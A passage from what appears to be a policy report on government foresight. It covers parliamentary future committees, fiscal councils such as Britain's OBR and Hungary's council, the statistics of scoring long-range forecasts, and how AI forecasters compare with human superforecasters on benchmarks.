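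In Estonia, the government wanted to host the foresight institute itself, but a few enthusiastic members of parliament won enough support to put it in parliament. In South Korea, two Speakers in a row argued for a future committee, but other members and the finance ministry opposed it, so parliament created a research institute instead. Germany's parliament twice rejected a full committee for the future because existing committees feared a "supercommittee" that could override them. A unit staffed by researchers is easier to create because it threatens politicians less than a committee of their colleagues would, but fewer politicians may feel it is theirs.

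*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* compares what foresight units do after they are set up. In spring 2020 its researchers emailed a survey to all 192 national legislatures, with separate questionnaires for upper and lower chambers. Only 16 per cent replied, so they also checked every parliament's website. They identified eight committees and two research institutes, and interviewed ten officials and members of parliament who knew these bodies well.

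The bodies were quite similar. They mostly choose cross-cutting subjects, consult experts and publish broad reports, with much less party discipline than ordinary committees. The study concludes that it is hard for such a body to be both politically influential and long-lived. One that interferes with established politicians risks being closed early, while a weaker one can survive if enough members find it useful.

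The website search makes the count fairly reliable, but the conclusion about influence is weaker because it rests on ten interviews across ten countries, or about one well-informed insider per body. The study could not measure how much support each body had among members of parliament. It also built its theory on Finland and tested it largely on committees that had copied Finland, so some of the similarity came from the copying.

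### Whether influence shortens a body's life

More recent figures only partly support the trade-off. Averchenkova and colleagues list 19 parliamentary bodies for the future, of which 15 were active in 2026. Only the Israeli and Hungarian commissioners had strong powers, and neither office kept those powers. Only three of the 17 weaker bodies have ended: the committees in the Argentine and Brazilian senates, and a temporary one in Paraguay's lower house.

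This apparently large difference rests on the same two commissioners, and most of the weaker bodies are young. Their current status can also be uncertain. Averchenkova and colleagues date the end of Brazil's committee to 2023, but Aceituno still listed it as active in July 2025.

The failures of weak bodies are more informative. Argentina's Senate created a purely consultative commission in mid-2019 to study the future of work over the next 10 to 20 years. The commission threatened nobody, but it ended after the government changed in December, without publishing its final report. Averchenkova and colleagues attribute the Argentine and Brazilian closures to changes in the majority or in the role of the committees' main sponsors.

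Chile is difficult for the theory in another way, because its committee has influenced legislation and survived for well over a decade. One explanation is that the committee mostly helped to create things that many politicians wanted, such as a ministry, while the Israeli commissioner's main power was to delay what they wanted. If this is right, a unit is in more danger when it obstructs politicians than when it influences them. A forecaster whose numbers ministers can use to justify a new programme should then be safer than one whose numbers mostly weaken the case for their plans. This would give forecasters an incentive to favour those plans at the expense of accuracy.

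### Defenders and budgets

Answering questions from all parties may be necessary for a unit to earn their trust, but it evidently isn't enough. The British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology offers some evidence that it helps. Committees can request its research, members of both houses sit on its politically balanced board, and it went from temporary funding to permanent status after 12 years. But the American office also took requests and had a balanced board, and it still failed to secure trust across parties.

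The British office and the Finnish committee both began as temporary bodies, and members made them permanent after seeing their work for years. The trial periods may have given politicians time to become willing to defend them. Trials may also have filtered out the bodies that nobody wanted, since an unpopular trial ends without much notice. Either way, a trial seems a sensible way to introduce an AI forecasting service, if it lasts long enough for members of more than one government to use it.

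The Estonian and South Korean institutes have survived so far, but this is weak evidence that their design protects them. Both are less than ten years old, and the American office lasted more than twice as long before losing its funding. The comparative study also raises doubts about whether they will last. In Estonia, the few members who take an active interest might not be enough to protect the institute in a hard budget year, although public recognition could make a cut more awkward.

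Long-term planning in South Korea has already suffered when governments changed. A ministry with "future planning" in its name lasted only from 2013 to 2017. The parliamentary institute has a broader political base, because every party recommends experts for its board and a new majority would already have some of its own choices on it. But the Speaker has a say in who leads the institute, what it studies and how much money it gets, so a hostile Speaker could weaken it considerably without abolishing it.

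## Fiscal councils: official forecasters that governments must use or answer

Ministers did not have to use the work of Estonia's Foresight Centre or Scotland's Futures Forum, but a finance minister needs an economic forecast because every budget requires an assumption about next year's tax receipts. In many countries a fiscal council now makes or checks this forecast. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) counted 39 councils at the end of 2016, two thirds of them founded after 2007.

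Fiscal councils' work concerns future generations because a government that borrows too much leaves later taxpayers with the debt. The mandate of Hungary's council mentioned "justice between present and future generations", according to WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*. Unlike scenario writers, councils publish numbers that other people can check. Most of these numbers cover the next few years, but some councils also project the public finances 50 years ahead.

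### Britain: the forecast behind the Budget

Until 2010 the Treasury made the forecasts for its own budgets, which gave chancellors a temptation to overstate growth so that tax cuts looked affordable. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) then took over. Its three independent members are responsible for every judgement in the forecast, and 52 permanent staff support them. The law requires at least two forecasts a year and an annual report on how accurate earlier ones were.

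The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) describes how it made the forecast for the October 2026 Budget. On 20 July the OBR gave the incoming Chancellor an assessment of the economy and the public finances. The government announced the Budget date on 31 July because the OBR is entitled to at least ten weeks' notice. Over the summer the OBR forecast growth, inflation, interest rates and unemployment under existing policy. Departments used these figures to forecast each tax and spending programme, and the OBR questioned their officials about the results. The OBR finished this version of the economic forecast on 8 September. The published forecast also includes the effects of the Budget's measures and runs to 2031-32.

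An earlier version of HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* states that the government has adopted the OBR's forecasts as its official ones and will explain to Parliament if it disagrees with them. The Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)* says that the chancellor need not accept the forecasts, but that the Treasury makes none of its own. A chancellor who disagreed would therefore have to find other forecasts and defend them in public.

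In September 2022, the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without an official forecast from the OBR. Investors sold British government bonds, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later. The missing forecast can't explain all of this, because the tax cuts were very large and some pension funds were fragile. Parliament still passed a law in 2024 requiring the OBR to assess any very large permanent tax or spending change, even if the Treasury has not asked it to.

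### The EU: produce or endorse

EU regulations from 2013 require euro-area countries to base their budgets on an economic forecast that an independent body has either produced or endorsed. Under endorsement, the finance ministry writes the forecast and the independent body decides whether to approve it. Before these rules, Belgium and the Netherlands already had independent bodies whose forecasts those preparing the budget had to use.

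Endorsement is probably the weaker arrangement, because the ministry chooses the starting number and a council will find it hard to refuse a forecast that is slightly optimistic but plausible. Many newer councils also have a "comply or explain" rule, under which the government must at least give reasons for departing from the council's views. Beetsma and colleagues thought the influence of such rules was unclear and experience with them mixed.

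### Whether councils reduce optimism

Across 24 countries, official budget forecasts were too optimistic by an average of about 0.3 per cent of GDP one year ahead and 1.9 per cent three years ahead. In the EU, growth has been about one percentage point lower than governments planned three years earlier, according to SUERF's *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*. Beetsma, Busse and colleagues found in *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?* that too much optimism about growth was the main reason for optimistic budget projections.

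The most useful test of councils is the 2018 study by Beetsma and colleagues. They used forecasts that 27 EU governments had reported under a system introduced in 1999 to compare years when a country had a council with years when it did not. They looked at forecasts of the following year's growth and primary balance, which is the government's income minus its spending, excluding interest. Their regressions controlled for lasting differences between countries, events that affected every country in the same year, debt, the state of the economy and the strength of budget rules.

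| Measure | Raw difference with a council | Difference after controls | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about growth | Over 0.1 points lower | 0.3 points lower | None |
| Optimism about the primary balance | 0.7% of GDP lower | 0.7% of GDP lower | Very weak |
| Size of growth errors in either direction | About 0.5 points smaller | 0.25 points larger | None |
| Size of primary balance errors in either direction | About 0.75% of GDP smaller | 1.1% of GDP smaller | Weak |

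The last result is the best supported. When a council was in place, errors in the budget forecast were smaller by about two thirds of their average size. That would be a big improvement, but the estimate passes only a lenient statistical test. The estimate for budget optimism is also large, but so imprecise that the true effect could plausibly be anything from 1.8 per cent of GDP less optimism to 0.3 per cent more.

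The apparent improvement in growth forecasts disappears after controlling for other factors, probably because most councils started work after the 2008 financial crisis, which had upset growth forecasts everywhere. Councils may also have less to add on growth because banks and international organisations publish their own growth forecasts, making it easy to spot a government that strays far from them. Far fewer of them forecast a government's budget.

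The study's clearest finding about optimism is that governments with stricter rules on debt and deficits made more optimistic budget forecasts, presumably because a rosy forecast is the easiest way to comply with a strict rule on paper. This should worry anyone who wants to attach consequences to a forecast, whoever makes it, because a government has more reason to influence a forecast when more depends on it.

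This evidence does not prove that the councils caused the improvement, since a country that was becoming more careful with money might have created a council as part of that change. Beetsma and colleagues looked for a statistical way to solve this problem and did not find one. They also could not tell whether legal independence or a protected budget made a council more effective. Gorčák and Šaroch (2022), in *Fiscal Councils in EU Member States*, studied budget decisions instead of forecasts and concluded more confidently that councils help to limit deficits, mainly by monitoring budget rules and endorsing forecasts. This makes a real effect more likely, but both studies rely on mostly the same countries.

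### Projections for fifty years

There is much less evidence that governments act on councils' long-range work. The OBR must report on whether the public finances are sustainable, and its projections show what would happen to debt over 50 years if policy stayed broadly as it is while the population aged. These are not strictly forecasts, because they assume policies that no government would keep for 50 years while its debt grew out of control. Nobody will therefore be able to score them against actual debt in the 2070s.

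EUIdeas' *Fiscal councils* presents councils as a remedy for political short-termism, partly because they supply information about the long term. In Britain, the Budget can go ahead without that information. The fiscal rules concern the next few years, so a chancellor can meet them all without considering the 2070s. The closest thing to an obligation to use the information is a 2015 change to the Charter, noted in the encyclopedia article *Office for Budget Responsibility*, which required the government to answer the OBR's report on fiscal risks within a year. A government can satisfy such a duty by describing its existing policies.

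This comparison is helpful because the same office, with the same staff and reputation, produces both kinds of number. Its five-year forecast shapes the Budget, while its 50-year projection mostly informs debate. The difference in procedure can't fully explain this, since the long-range figures are also far more uncertain and the people they concern are not yet voting. Still, the comparison shows that the success of fiscal councils is weak evidence that governments would act on a forecast for 2045.

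### How Hungary's council lost its staff

Hungary's council began work in 2009, after the country needed an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund and the EU. Its chair, George Kopits, described its work in *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits, 2011). Parliament unanimously elected the three members to nine-year terms. They could not block a budget, so they relied on public opinion and financial markets. During the debate on the 2010 budget, their staff checked about 300 proposed amendments in three days and found that most broke the rule against adding to the deficit.

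The council had some success with the Socialist government, which wanted to stop reporting the losses of state-owned companies but withdrew its support for the idea after the council protested. Fidesz revived the proposal after winning power in 2010 and passed it despite the council's objections. The council had the same powers in both cases, but the Socialists were governing under the terms of the loan and had more need to look responsible to lenders.

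In November 2010 the council criticised the new government's first full budget. It considered the medium-term projections "grossly optimistic" because they assumed too much extra growth from a flat income tax. MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reports that the council also complained that the budget gave too little detail on how the government had reached its main figures. A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding. According to WordDisk, its budget fell from 835 million forints to 10 million. Parliament abolished the staff and replaced the members with a part-time chair, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office.

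The government's official reason was to save money. Kopits is not a neutral witness, but the timing makes that reason hard to believe, even allowing for the wider centralisation that also took away the future generations commissioner's independence. Domokos, who sat on the new council as head of the State Audit Office, wrote instead that the council had received "strengthened mandates".

Domokos had a point, because the new constitution required parliament to get the council's prior consent to pass a budget, a power the council's predecessor never had. But the council had no analysts of its own to help it decide when to refuse. Its current chair, Gábor Horváth, has also explained that the veto covers only whether a budget meets the formal debt rule, according to Tóbiás (2026), in *Újabb ütést vitt be a Tisza*.

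The Tisza government moved in July 2026 to end the veto and give the council its own budget line. In October the council unanimously raised no fundamental objection to the government's 2027 budget, as Székely (2026) reports in *Nem talált kivetnivalót a Magyar-kormány első költségvetésében a Költségvetési Tanács*. A working group was due to propose wider reforms by 30 November, including changes to the council's structure, according to Portfolio's *Döntött a kormány* (2026). Restoring the council's analysts probably matters more than keeping its veto.

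The original council's fate does not fit well with the theory that strong powers provoke abolition, because its criticism was enough to provoke the government even though it had no power to block anything. Protests in the press and a bad reaction in financial markets did not save it. Kopits contrasts this with the case of the central bank's governor, whom the government failed to remove because the European Central Bank objected that doing so would break an EU treaty.

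### The British office since the 2025 leak

On 26 November 2025, the OBR's forecast appeared online before the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had delivered the Budget, revealing £26 billion of tax rises. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December, according to Arab News' *UK budget watchdog head quits over early release of Reeves' budget* (2025). Investigators called the leak the "worst failure" in the OBR's history and found that somebody had also opened the spring forecast early, as Civil Service World's *OBR chair Richard Hughes quits over Budget-document bungle* reports. The Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, confirmed the economist Jonathan Haskel as the next chair only in July 2026.

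The leak came from a badly configured website, so it was no reason to trust the forecasts less. A change to the OBR's duties may matter more in the long run. The government wanted the OBR to keep making two forecasts a year but to assess only once, at the Budget, whether ministers were meeting their fiscal rules. *Changes to OBR legislation* (Treasury Committee, 2026) pointed out that the law still required two assessments. HM Treasury replied that it was amending the law through a finance bill and that the International Monetary Fund had recommended the change.

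There is a good case for it. The Institute for Government argues that forecasts change unpredictably, and that chancellors who rush to correct a small movement in spring can make long-term policy worse. With two forecasts a year, outsiders can still see roughly where the government stands. But the episode shows that a government with a majority can reduce its forecaster's duties in an ordinary finance bill.

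### Why governments act on modest forecasts

Governments use these forecasts mainly because a budget cannot go ahead without numbers, rather than for their accuracy. Kopits, who ran a council, concedes that councils' forecasts are not necessarily more accurate than other official or private ones, though councils do publish their data and methods. The British government has only one official set of numbers, and in October 2026, eleven months after the leak, the Budget again came with an OBR forecast.

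Foresight reports have no such place in the budget procedure. Finnish financial planners can leave out the ministries' scenarios and still produce a complete budget. A British chancellor who left out the OBR's forecast would have to replace it and explain why. The duty to explain helps, but much of its force comes from someone needing the forecast anyway. It also depends on the government wanting to look credible, which Hungary's government after 2010 evidently cared less about.

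Critics can fairly object that this gives unelected economists a say over taxes. In October the OBR expected the government to meet its main fiscal rule, but by a margin that was small compared with the risks to the forecast (Hall-Strutt, 2026, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*). If the OBR's three members had been slightly gloomier about growth, the Chancellor might have needed further tax rises or spending cuts to meet the rule.

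Kopits replies that a council only assesses the budget, and that it should have no power to enforce its view because elected politicians must decide who pays and who benefits. In Britain, ministers also write the fiscal rules, decide how to meet them and choose how much margin to leave. Small changes in the forecast matter when a chancellor chooses to leave almost no margin.

The reply is mostly convincing, although it understates how hard it is to reject a forecast when the Treasury has no alternative. It is less convincing for Hungary's later council, which could block a budget. According to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*, the EU complained that this power restricted an elected parliament and could even allow the President to dissolve it.

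The British arrangement also depends on people who answer for the forecast. When the government first gave the OBR the job of forecasting, a committee of MPs warned that the step was "not without risk" and would bring benefits only if the OBR's independence was beyond doubt and its competence established, according to the UK government's reply to the committee. MPs can ask the OBR's three members why they expect productivity to rise and press them if the answer is poor. If an AI model produced the official number, somebody would still have to answer for it in this way.

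## How far long-range forecasts can be checked, whether people or machines make them

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility reports every year on how accurate its earlier forecasts were. It can do this because its Budget forecasts look only about five years ahead. Anyone who gives a government a forecast for 2045 must ask the government to trust it long before its accuracy can be checked. The government can calculate how long it must wait for a track record with fairly simple arithmetic, which is the same whether a person or an AI model makes the forecasts.

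### Brier scores and calibration

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a council will miss its recycling target and a 30 per cent chance that the local hospital will close. The council misses its target, so the first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The hospital stays open, so the second scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The forecaster's Brier score is the average of the two, 0.065.

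Lower scores are better. Answering 50 per cent to every question gives 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, so a forecaster with a higher score would have done better by giving that answer every time. Scores also depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so comparing forecasters is fair only if they answered the same questions or their scores are adjusted for difficulty.

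The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely has an expected score of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.25 if they say 90 per cent to sound more decisive. An adviser may still want to please a minister, but exaggerating will not improve the adviser's record.

Calibration is a separate test. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is good at telling likely events from unlikely ones can have a good Brier score and still be overconfident.

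This is a particular problem for rare disasters. Suppose a model gives a 2 per cent chance to floods that really have a 10 per cent chance. Its expected Brier score on those questions is 0.0964, while a forecast of 10 per cent would score 0.09. The gap is small, but a town that should build a flood wall if the risk is above 5 per cent would wrongly decide not to build one if it trusted the model.

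### Why a ten-year record takes decades to build

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, one scores 0.02 better on average, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. The worse forecaster will still win on many questions through luck. These numbers are illustrative, but a gap of 0.02 is realistic. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a proposed test for AI forecasters, estimates that a forecaster's edge over a busy prediction market is only about 0.01 to 0.03.

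The standard error of the average gap is 0.15 divided by the square root of the number of questions. By the usual convention, the gap is convincing once it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. That takes (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² questions, or about 216. The flood example happens to need the same number, because its much smaller gap also varies much less.

At 20 questions a year, 216 questions take about 11 years to resolve. But if every forecast looks ten years ahead, none resolves in the first ten years. A service that started in January 2027 would have its first results in 2037 and the 216 it needs in late 2047. That is about 21 years, the length of three full terms of a Welsh Future Generations Commissioner or about five Finnish parliaments.

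| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed | Years of results at 20 a year | Total, including the ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 864 | 43 | 53 years |
| 0.02 | 216 | 11 | 21 years |
| 0.05 | 35 | 2 | 12 years |
| 0.10 | 9 | Less than 1 | Under 11 years |

A very bad forecaster is therefore much easier to identify than a slightly inferior one, and avoiding bad forecasters may be what a government needs most. However, the table understates the number of questions needed to detect small gaps. With 216 questions, a real gap of 0.02 would be missed by chance about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 441 questions, or 22 years of results after the first ten years.

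An AI model can answer thousands of questions in a day, so a government could ask all 216 at once. They would all resolve in 2037, which would cut the wait from 21 years to ten. Asking more questions would not shorten the wait further, because the answers still could not be checked before 2037.

Asking all the questions at once also makes them less independent, because one war or pandemic can change the answers to dozens of them. If the score differences on every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.05, even an unlimited number of questions would be no more informative than 20 independent ones. Spreading the questions over many subjects and starting years would help, but the later starting years would lengthen the wait for results.

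By 2037, the government would probably also have replaced the model that made the forecasts. The record would still be useful if the same people ran the service in much the same way, but more as evidence about the service than about its newest model.

### Long-range forecasts by people

Human experts have been making long-range forecasts for much longer than AI has, but few gave probabilities that anyone could score. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. They could not all be right, and Tetlock spent the following decades collecting and scoring experts' predictions.

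*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Tetlock and three colleagues, is one of the few tests of forecasts over a very long period. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead on subjects that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage even at shorter range.

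This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that knowledge can still help with forecasts many years ahead. But borders and nuclear arsenals rarely change, so a forecaster can do well by mostly predicting no change. The results may not apply to subjects that change faster, such as technology or employment.

The accuracy of forecasts about AI can vary a lot by subject. *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, described the following five years in some detail. According to Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), the essay's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that develop into agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions did not. A single essay is weak evidence, especially since people remember this one partly because it did well. Still, many of a government's long-range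 questions are about politics, the economy and society, where the essay did worse.

A good record on one subject may also fail to carry over to another. Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly done very well at predicting world events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions about AI with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders overestimated it slightly, even though they have an obvious interest in optimism and few people would have picked them as the best guides.

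### Finland's technology rankings

People can partly check old predictions from Finland's Committee for the Future. The committee published rankings of 100 emerging technologies in 2013 and 2018, and an AI-assisted successor in 2026. Each edition covers about the next 20 years. *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a history of the project from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology offices, also lists a 2016 follow-up study.

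According to *Radical Technology Inquirer* (Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, 2022), the 2018 ranking divided society into 20 functions, such as passenger transport and health care. Each technology received between 0 and 20 points for its likely importance to each function. The designers added up the points and multiplied the total by a mark for how mature the technology was. Neural networks and deep learning came first, with 191 points and a maturity mark of 5, for a final score of 955. Driverless cars and trucks came second with 670.

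This method favours technologies that are moderately useful across many functions. Cloud computing scored 399 without earning more than 10 points for any function. Curing and preventing dementia scored 132, despite earning the full 20 points for health care. A government might reasonably care more about dementia, so the ranking is not a list of priorities.

In the 2016 follow-up, the 25 technologies ranked highest in 2013 had matured fastest on average, the next 25 second fastest, and so on through all four groups, although there were "some clear misses". A ranking with no predictive value would be unlikely to put all four groups in the right order.

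But the follow-up covered only three of the 20 years, and a technology that matures quickly at first can still stall. The account also comes from people who designed the method or used it in the committee's work, and they acknowledge that two of them had a strong role in scoring how much each technology would matter. Linturi and colleagues suggest that technologies useful to many industries attract more investment, which would explain the result. If so, the method may have identified something that drives progress, but they did not test this explanation.

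Nobody can calculate a Brier score for these rankings, because 955 points is not a probability. A reviewer in 2037 could check whether the top technologies had matured faster than the others, but not whether the 2018 edition's rankings were overconfident about any of them. Ranking deep learning first looks good in 2026, although the field was already getting a lot of attention in 2018.

The 2018 edition also compared its scores with those from 2013 to see which parts of society were changing fastest. Transport came first, energy supply was near the bottom, and education and its qualifications were second to last. Then the pandemic forced schools to teach remotely, and the war in Ukraine appeared to speed up change in energy. Both events, which Linturi and colleagues mention in a footnote, illustrate how a single shock can upset several long-range judgements at once.

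Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) describe the latest edition in *Societal transformations 2026*. The team used generative AI in most steps of the method to produce a new ranking that extends to 2045. They designed the appendices, which run to more than 2,000 pages, mainly for AI systems to read. Even if the 2013 list proved very accurate, that would be only weak evidence about the new ranking, because AI now does much of the work.

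The new edition publishes its scoring criteria, its sources and a maturity assessment for each technology, which should make it easier for an outsider to repeat the assessment in 2030 or 2035. The committee could make the ranking much easier to check by adding probabilities, such as the chance that a technology will reach a given level of maturity by 2030.

### AI against the best human forecasters

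On questions that resolve within weeks or months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, continually adds questions about future events. Some are about data series such as economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In the institute's recent *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute then expected AI to catch up around November 2026.

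In July 2026, a few months earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, makes forecasts with several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

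Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes such comparisons. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out that in April the superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, where higher is better. Cassi's July result largely answers that point. But the company's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. This objection is fair. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

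Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than they would have by copying the price. None had clearly beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A government asking about 2045 will rarely find an active market to copy, so the market questions are a poor guide to how a forecaster would do without one.

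Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares people and AI more directly. In its tournaments, ten professional forecasters and many AI systems answer some of the same questions, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 questions that resolved between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in three months. A team of the ten best AI systems finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that luck could easily explain. By contrast, a similar team was 20 points behind on 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025.

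The gap shrank again over the summer, to 0.26 points (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring. The choice of systems matters a lot, since a team of all 274 AI systems finished about 12 points behind.

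*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August an AI system was in first place in another Metaculus competition and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public. The different tests agree well enough that it is hard to doubt that AI systems and human forecasters are nearly equal on short-range questions. The tests are much weaker evidence about forecasts over ten years or more, because Metaculus scored its spring questions within about five months.

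### Whether AI models know what they don't know

There is less evidence on how well calibrated the newest AI forecasters are. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. The study concluded that models were worse at judging their own uncertainty than at forecasting. AI forecasting has improved a great deal in the year since, so a government should test the calibration of the particular system it plans to use.

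### Questions about what a policy would do

Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen. A minister considering a flood barrier needs a conditional forecast, such as the chance of serious damage by 2045 with the barrier and without it. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models have probably improved since then, but experts who spoke to Alexander thought they were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute was working on a new test.

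Half of the minister's forecast can never be checked. If the government builds the barrier, nobody will find out how much damage there would have been without it. Fiscal councils' 50-year projections have the same problem.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a minister who is deciding whether to build a flood barrier. Towns build barriers when they are in danger, so a forecaster might rightly give a higher chance of flooding to towns that build one, but the minister needs to know how the barrier would change the risk. Alexander reports that researchers are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can return to a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This is a clever way to test whether a model can tell causation from correlation, although success in a game would be weak evidence that it could do so for real policy.

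A forecast can also change the outcome used to score it. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that a prediction may come true because decision-makers, markets or the public react to it. But if a model gives a 60 per cent chance of a water shortage and the government prevents it by building reservoirs in response, the model gets a poor Brier score even though its forecast was useful. The more authority a forecaster has, the more often its forecasts will affect outcomes, and the harder its record will be to interpret.

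### Testing forecasters on the past

Researchers can avoid the wait by pretending it is an earlier date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* includes a question dated 1 July 2026 on whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would be above the 0.6 per cent first published for the previous quarter. The AI may use only information published before that date. The official figure came out on 13 August, so the researchers can score the answer immediately.

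When a model is tested on past questions, the answers can leak. A web search may return an article updated after the event, or the model's training data may include the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. In this test on past questions, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65 per cent of search results.

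The difference between the scores is also small. If a leak reduced a question's score from 0.111 to zero, leaks on fewer than 3% of questions would explain the system's whole lead. The developers also tested the system on 64 live market questions, which they acknowledged were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. If the spread were the same as in the waiting-time example, a test of that size could reliably detect only a gap well above 0.037.

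Leakage, where a model has already learned the outcome it is asked to forecast, is a much bigger problem for long-range tests than for short-range ones. For a short-range test, researchers can choose events that happened after the model's training ended. A ten-year test would need a question from 2016 and a model trained on nothing written since then. Current models were trained on a great deal of text about the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and they may not ignore it even when told to. Developers could train a new model only on text from before 2016, but it would have much less to learn from, so its results would be weak evidence about the models governments use now.

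Hindsight also affects which questions people write when they test a model on past events. Someone writing a test in 2026 will naturally ask about a pandemic, whereas an official in 2016 might not have thought to. Such a test can measure how well a model answers questions that turned out to matter, but governments also need someone to think of those questions in advance.

### Consistency checks and early indicators

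Some mistakes in a forecast can be found before the outcome is known. If a model gives a 35 per cent chance that the Atlantic currents will collapse by 2040 and a 30 per cent chance that they will do so by 2045, at least one figure must be wrong. The chance of two events together also cannot be higher than the chance of either one alone. An AI model is easy to check this way because it can answer hundreds of related questions. The checks work as well for forecasts about 2045 as for forecasts about next month.

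But consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. A model might give a 1 per cent chance of collapse by 2040 and 2 per cent by 2045 when the right figures are 20 and 30 per cent. Those forecasts would pass the check and still leave Finland's farmers unprepared. A government can therefore reject a forecaster that fails a consistency check, but should not trust a forecaster just because it passes.

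Early indicators provide real-world evidence about a long-range forecast. A forecaster who expects the currents to collapse by 2045 could also predict their strength in 2028 and 2030. If those predictions fail, the government has good reason to doubt the longer forecast long before 2045. The 2016 follow-up to the Finnish technology ranking was a check of this kind.

The weakness is that the link between the indicator and the final outcome is itself an untested long-range forecast. The link is especially doubtful if change can come suddenly, because a forecaster could predict the currents correctly for 15 years and still miss the collapse. According to Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, experts told Finland's Committee for the Future that the government's scenarios gave too little weight to ecological tipping points, beyond which change can be rapid and irreversible.

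Early indicators are most useful when the outcome builds up gradually. Most of the people who will be pensioners in 2045 are already alive, so errors in a forecast of their number should start to show in death and migration figures within a few years. A government could reasonably give such a forecast more weight if it had been accurate for five years. The government would learn much less from five years of seemingly accurate forecasts about a war or the collapse of the Atlantic currents, because a forecaster who badly underestimates the risk can look right every year until the event happens.

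## How governments use AI in foresight, and how officials treat machine advice

Foresight teams in government mostly use AI to read documents, sort findings and draft scenarios. This saves them time but rarely produces a numerical forecast that could later be scored for accuracy. The best evidence on how officials would treat such a forecast comes from experiments on much more immediate questions, such as which teacher should lose a contract or what illness a patient has.

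### What foresight teams ask AI to do

*AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, gives the broadest picture of current practice. In mid-2025 the two organisations surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries and found that about two thirds already used AI. Of those users, 69 per cent used it to analyse or cluster trends, 63 per cent to develop scenarios and 60 per cent for horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change.

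Predictive modelling and forecasting were less common. Even in civil society groups, which did the most, only a third of AI users did either.

These figures can't show how many governments use AI, because the experts came from three networks of foresight professionals and many worked for companies, universities or civil society groups. Individual cases are better evidence of how public bodies use AI.

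| Task | Documented use by public bodies | How established it is |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning sources | An Australian state government used language models to read thousands of pages of policy documents | Common among foresight experts |
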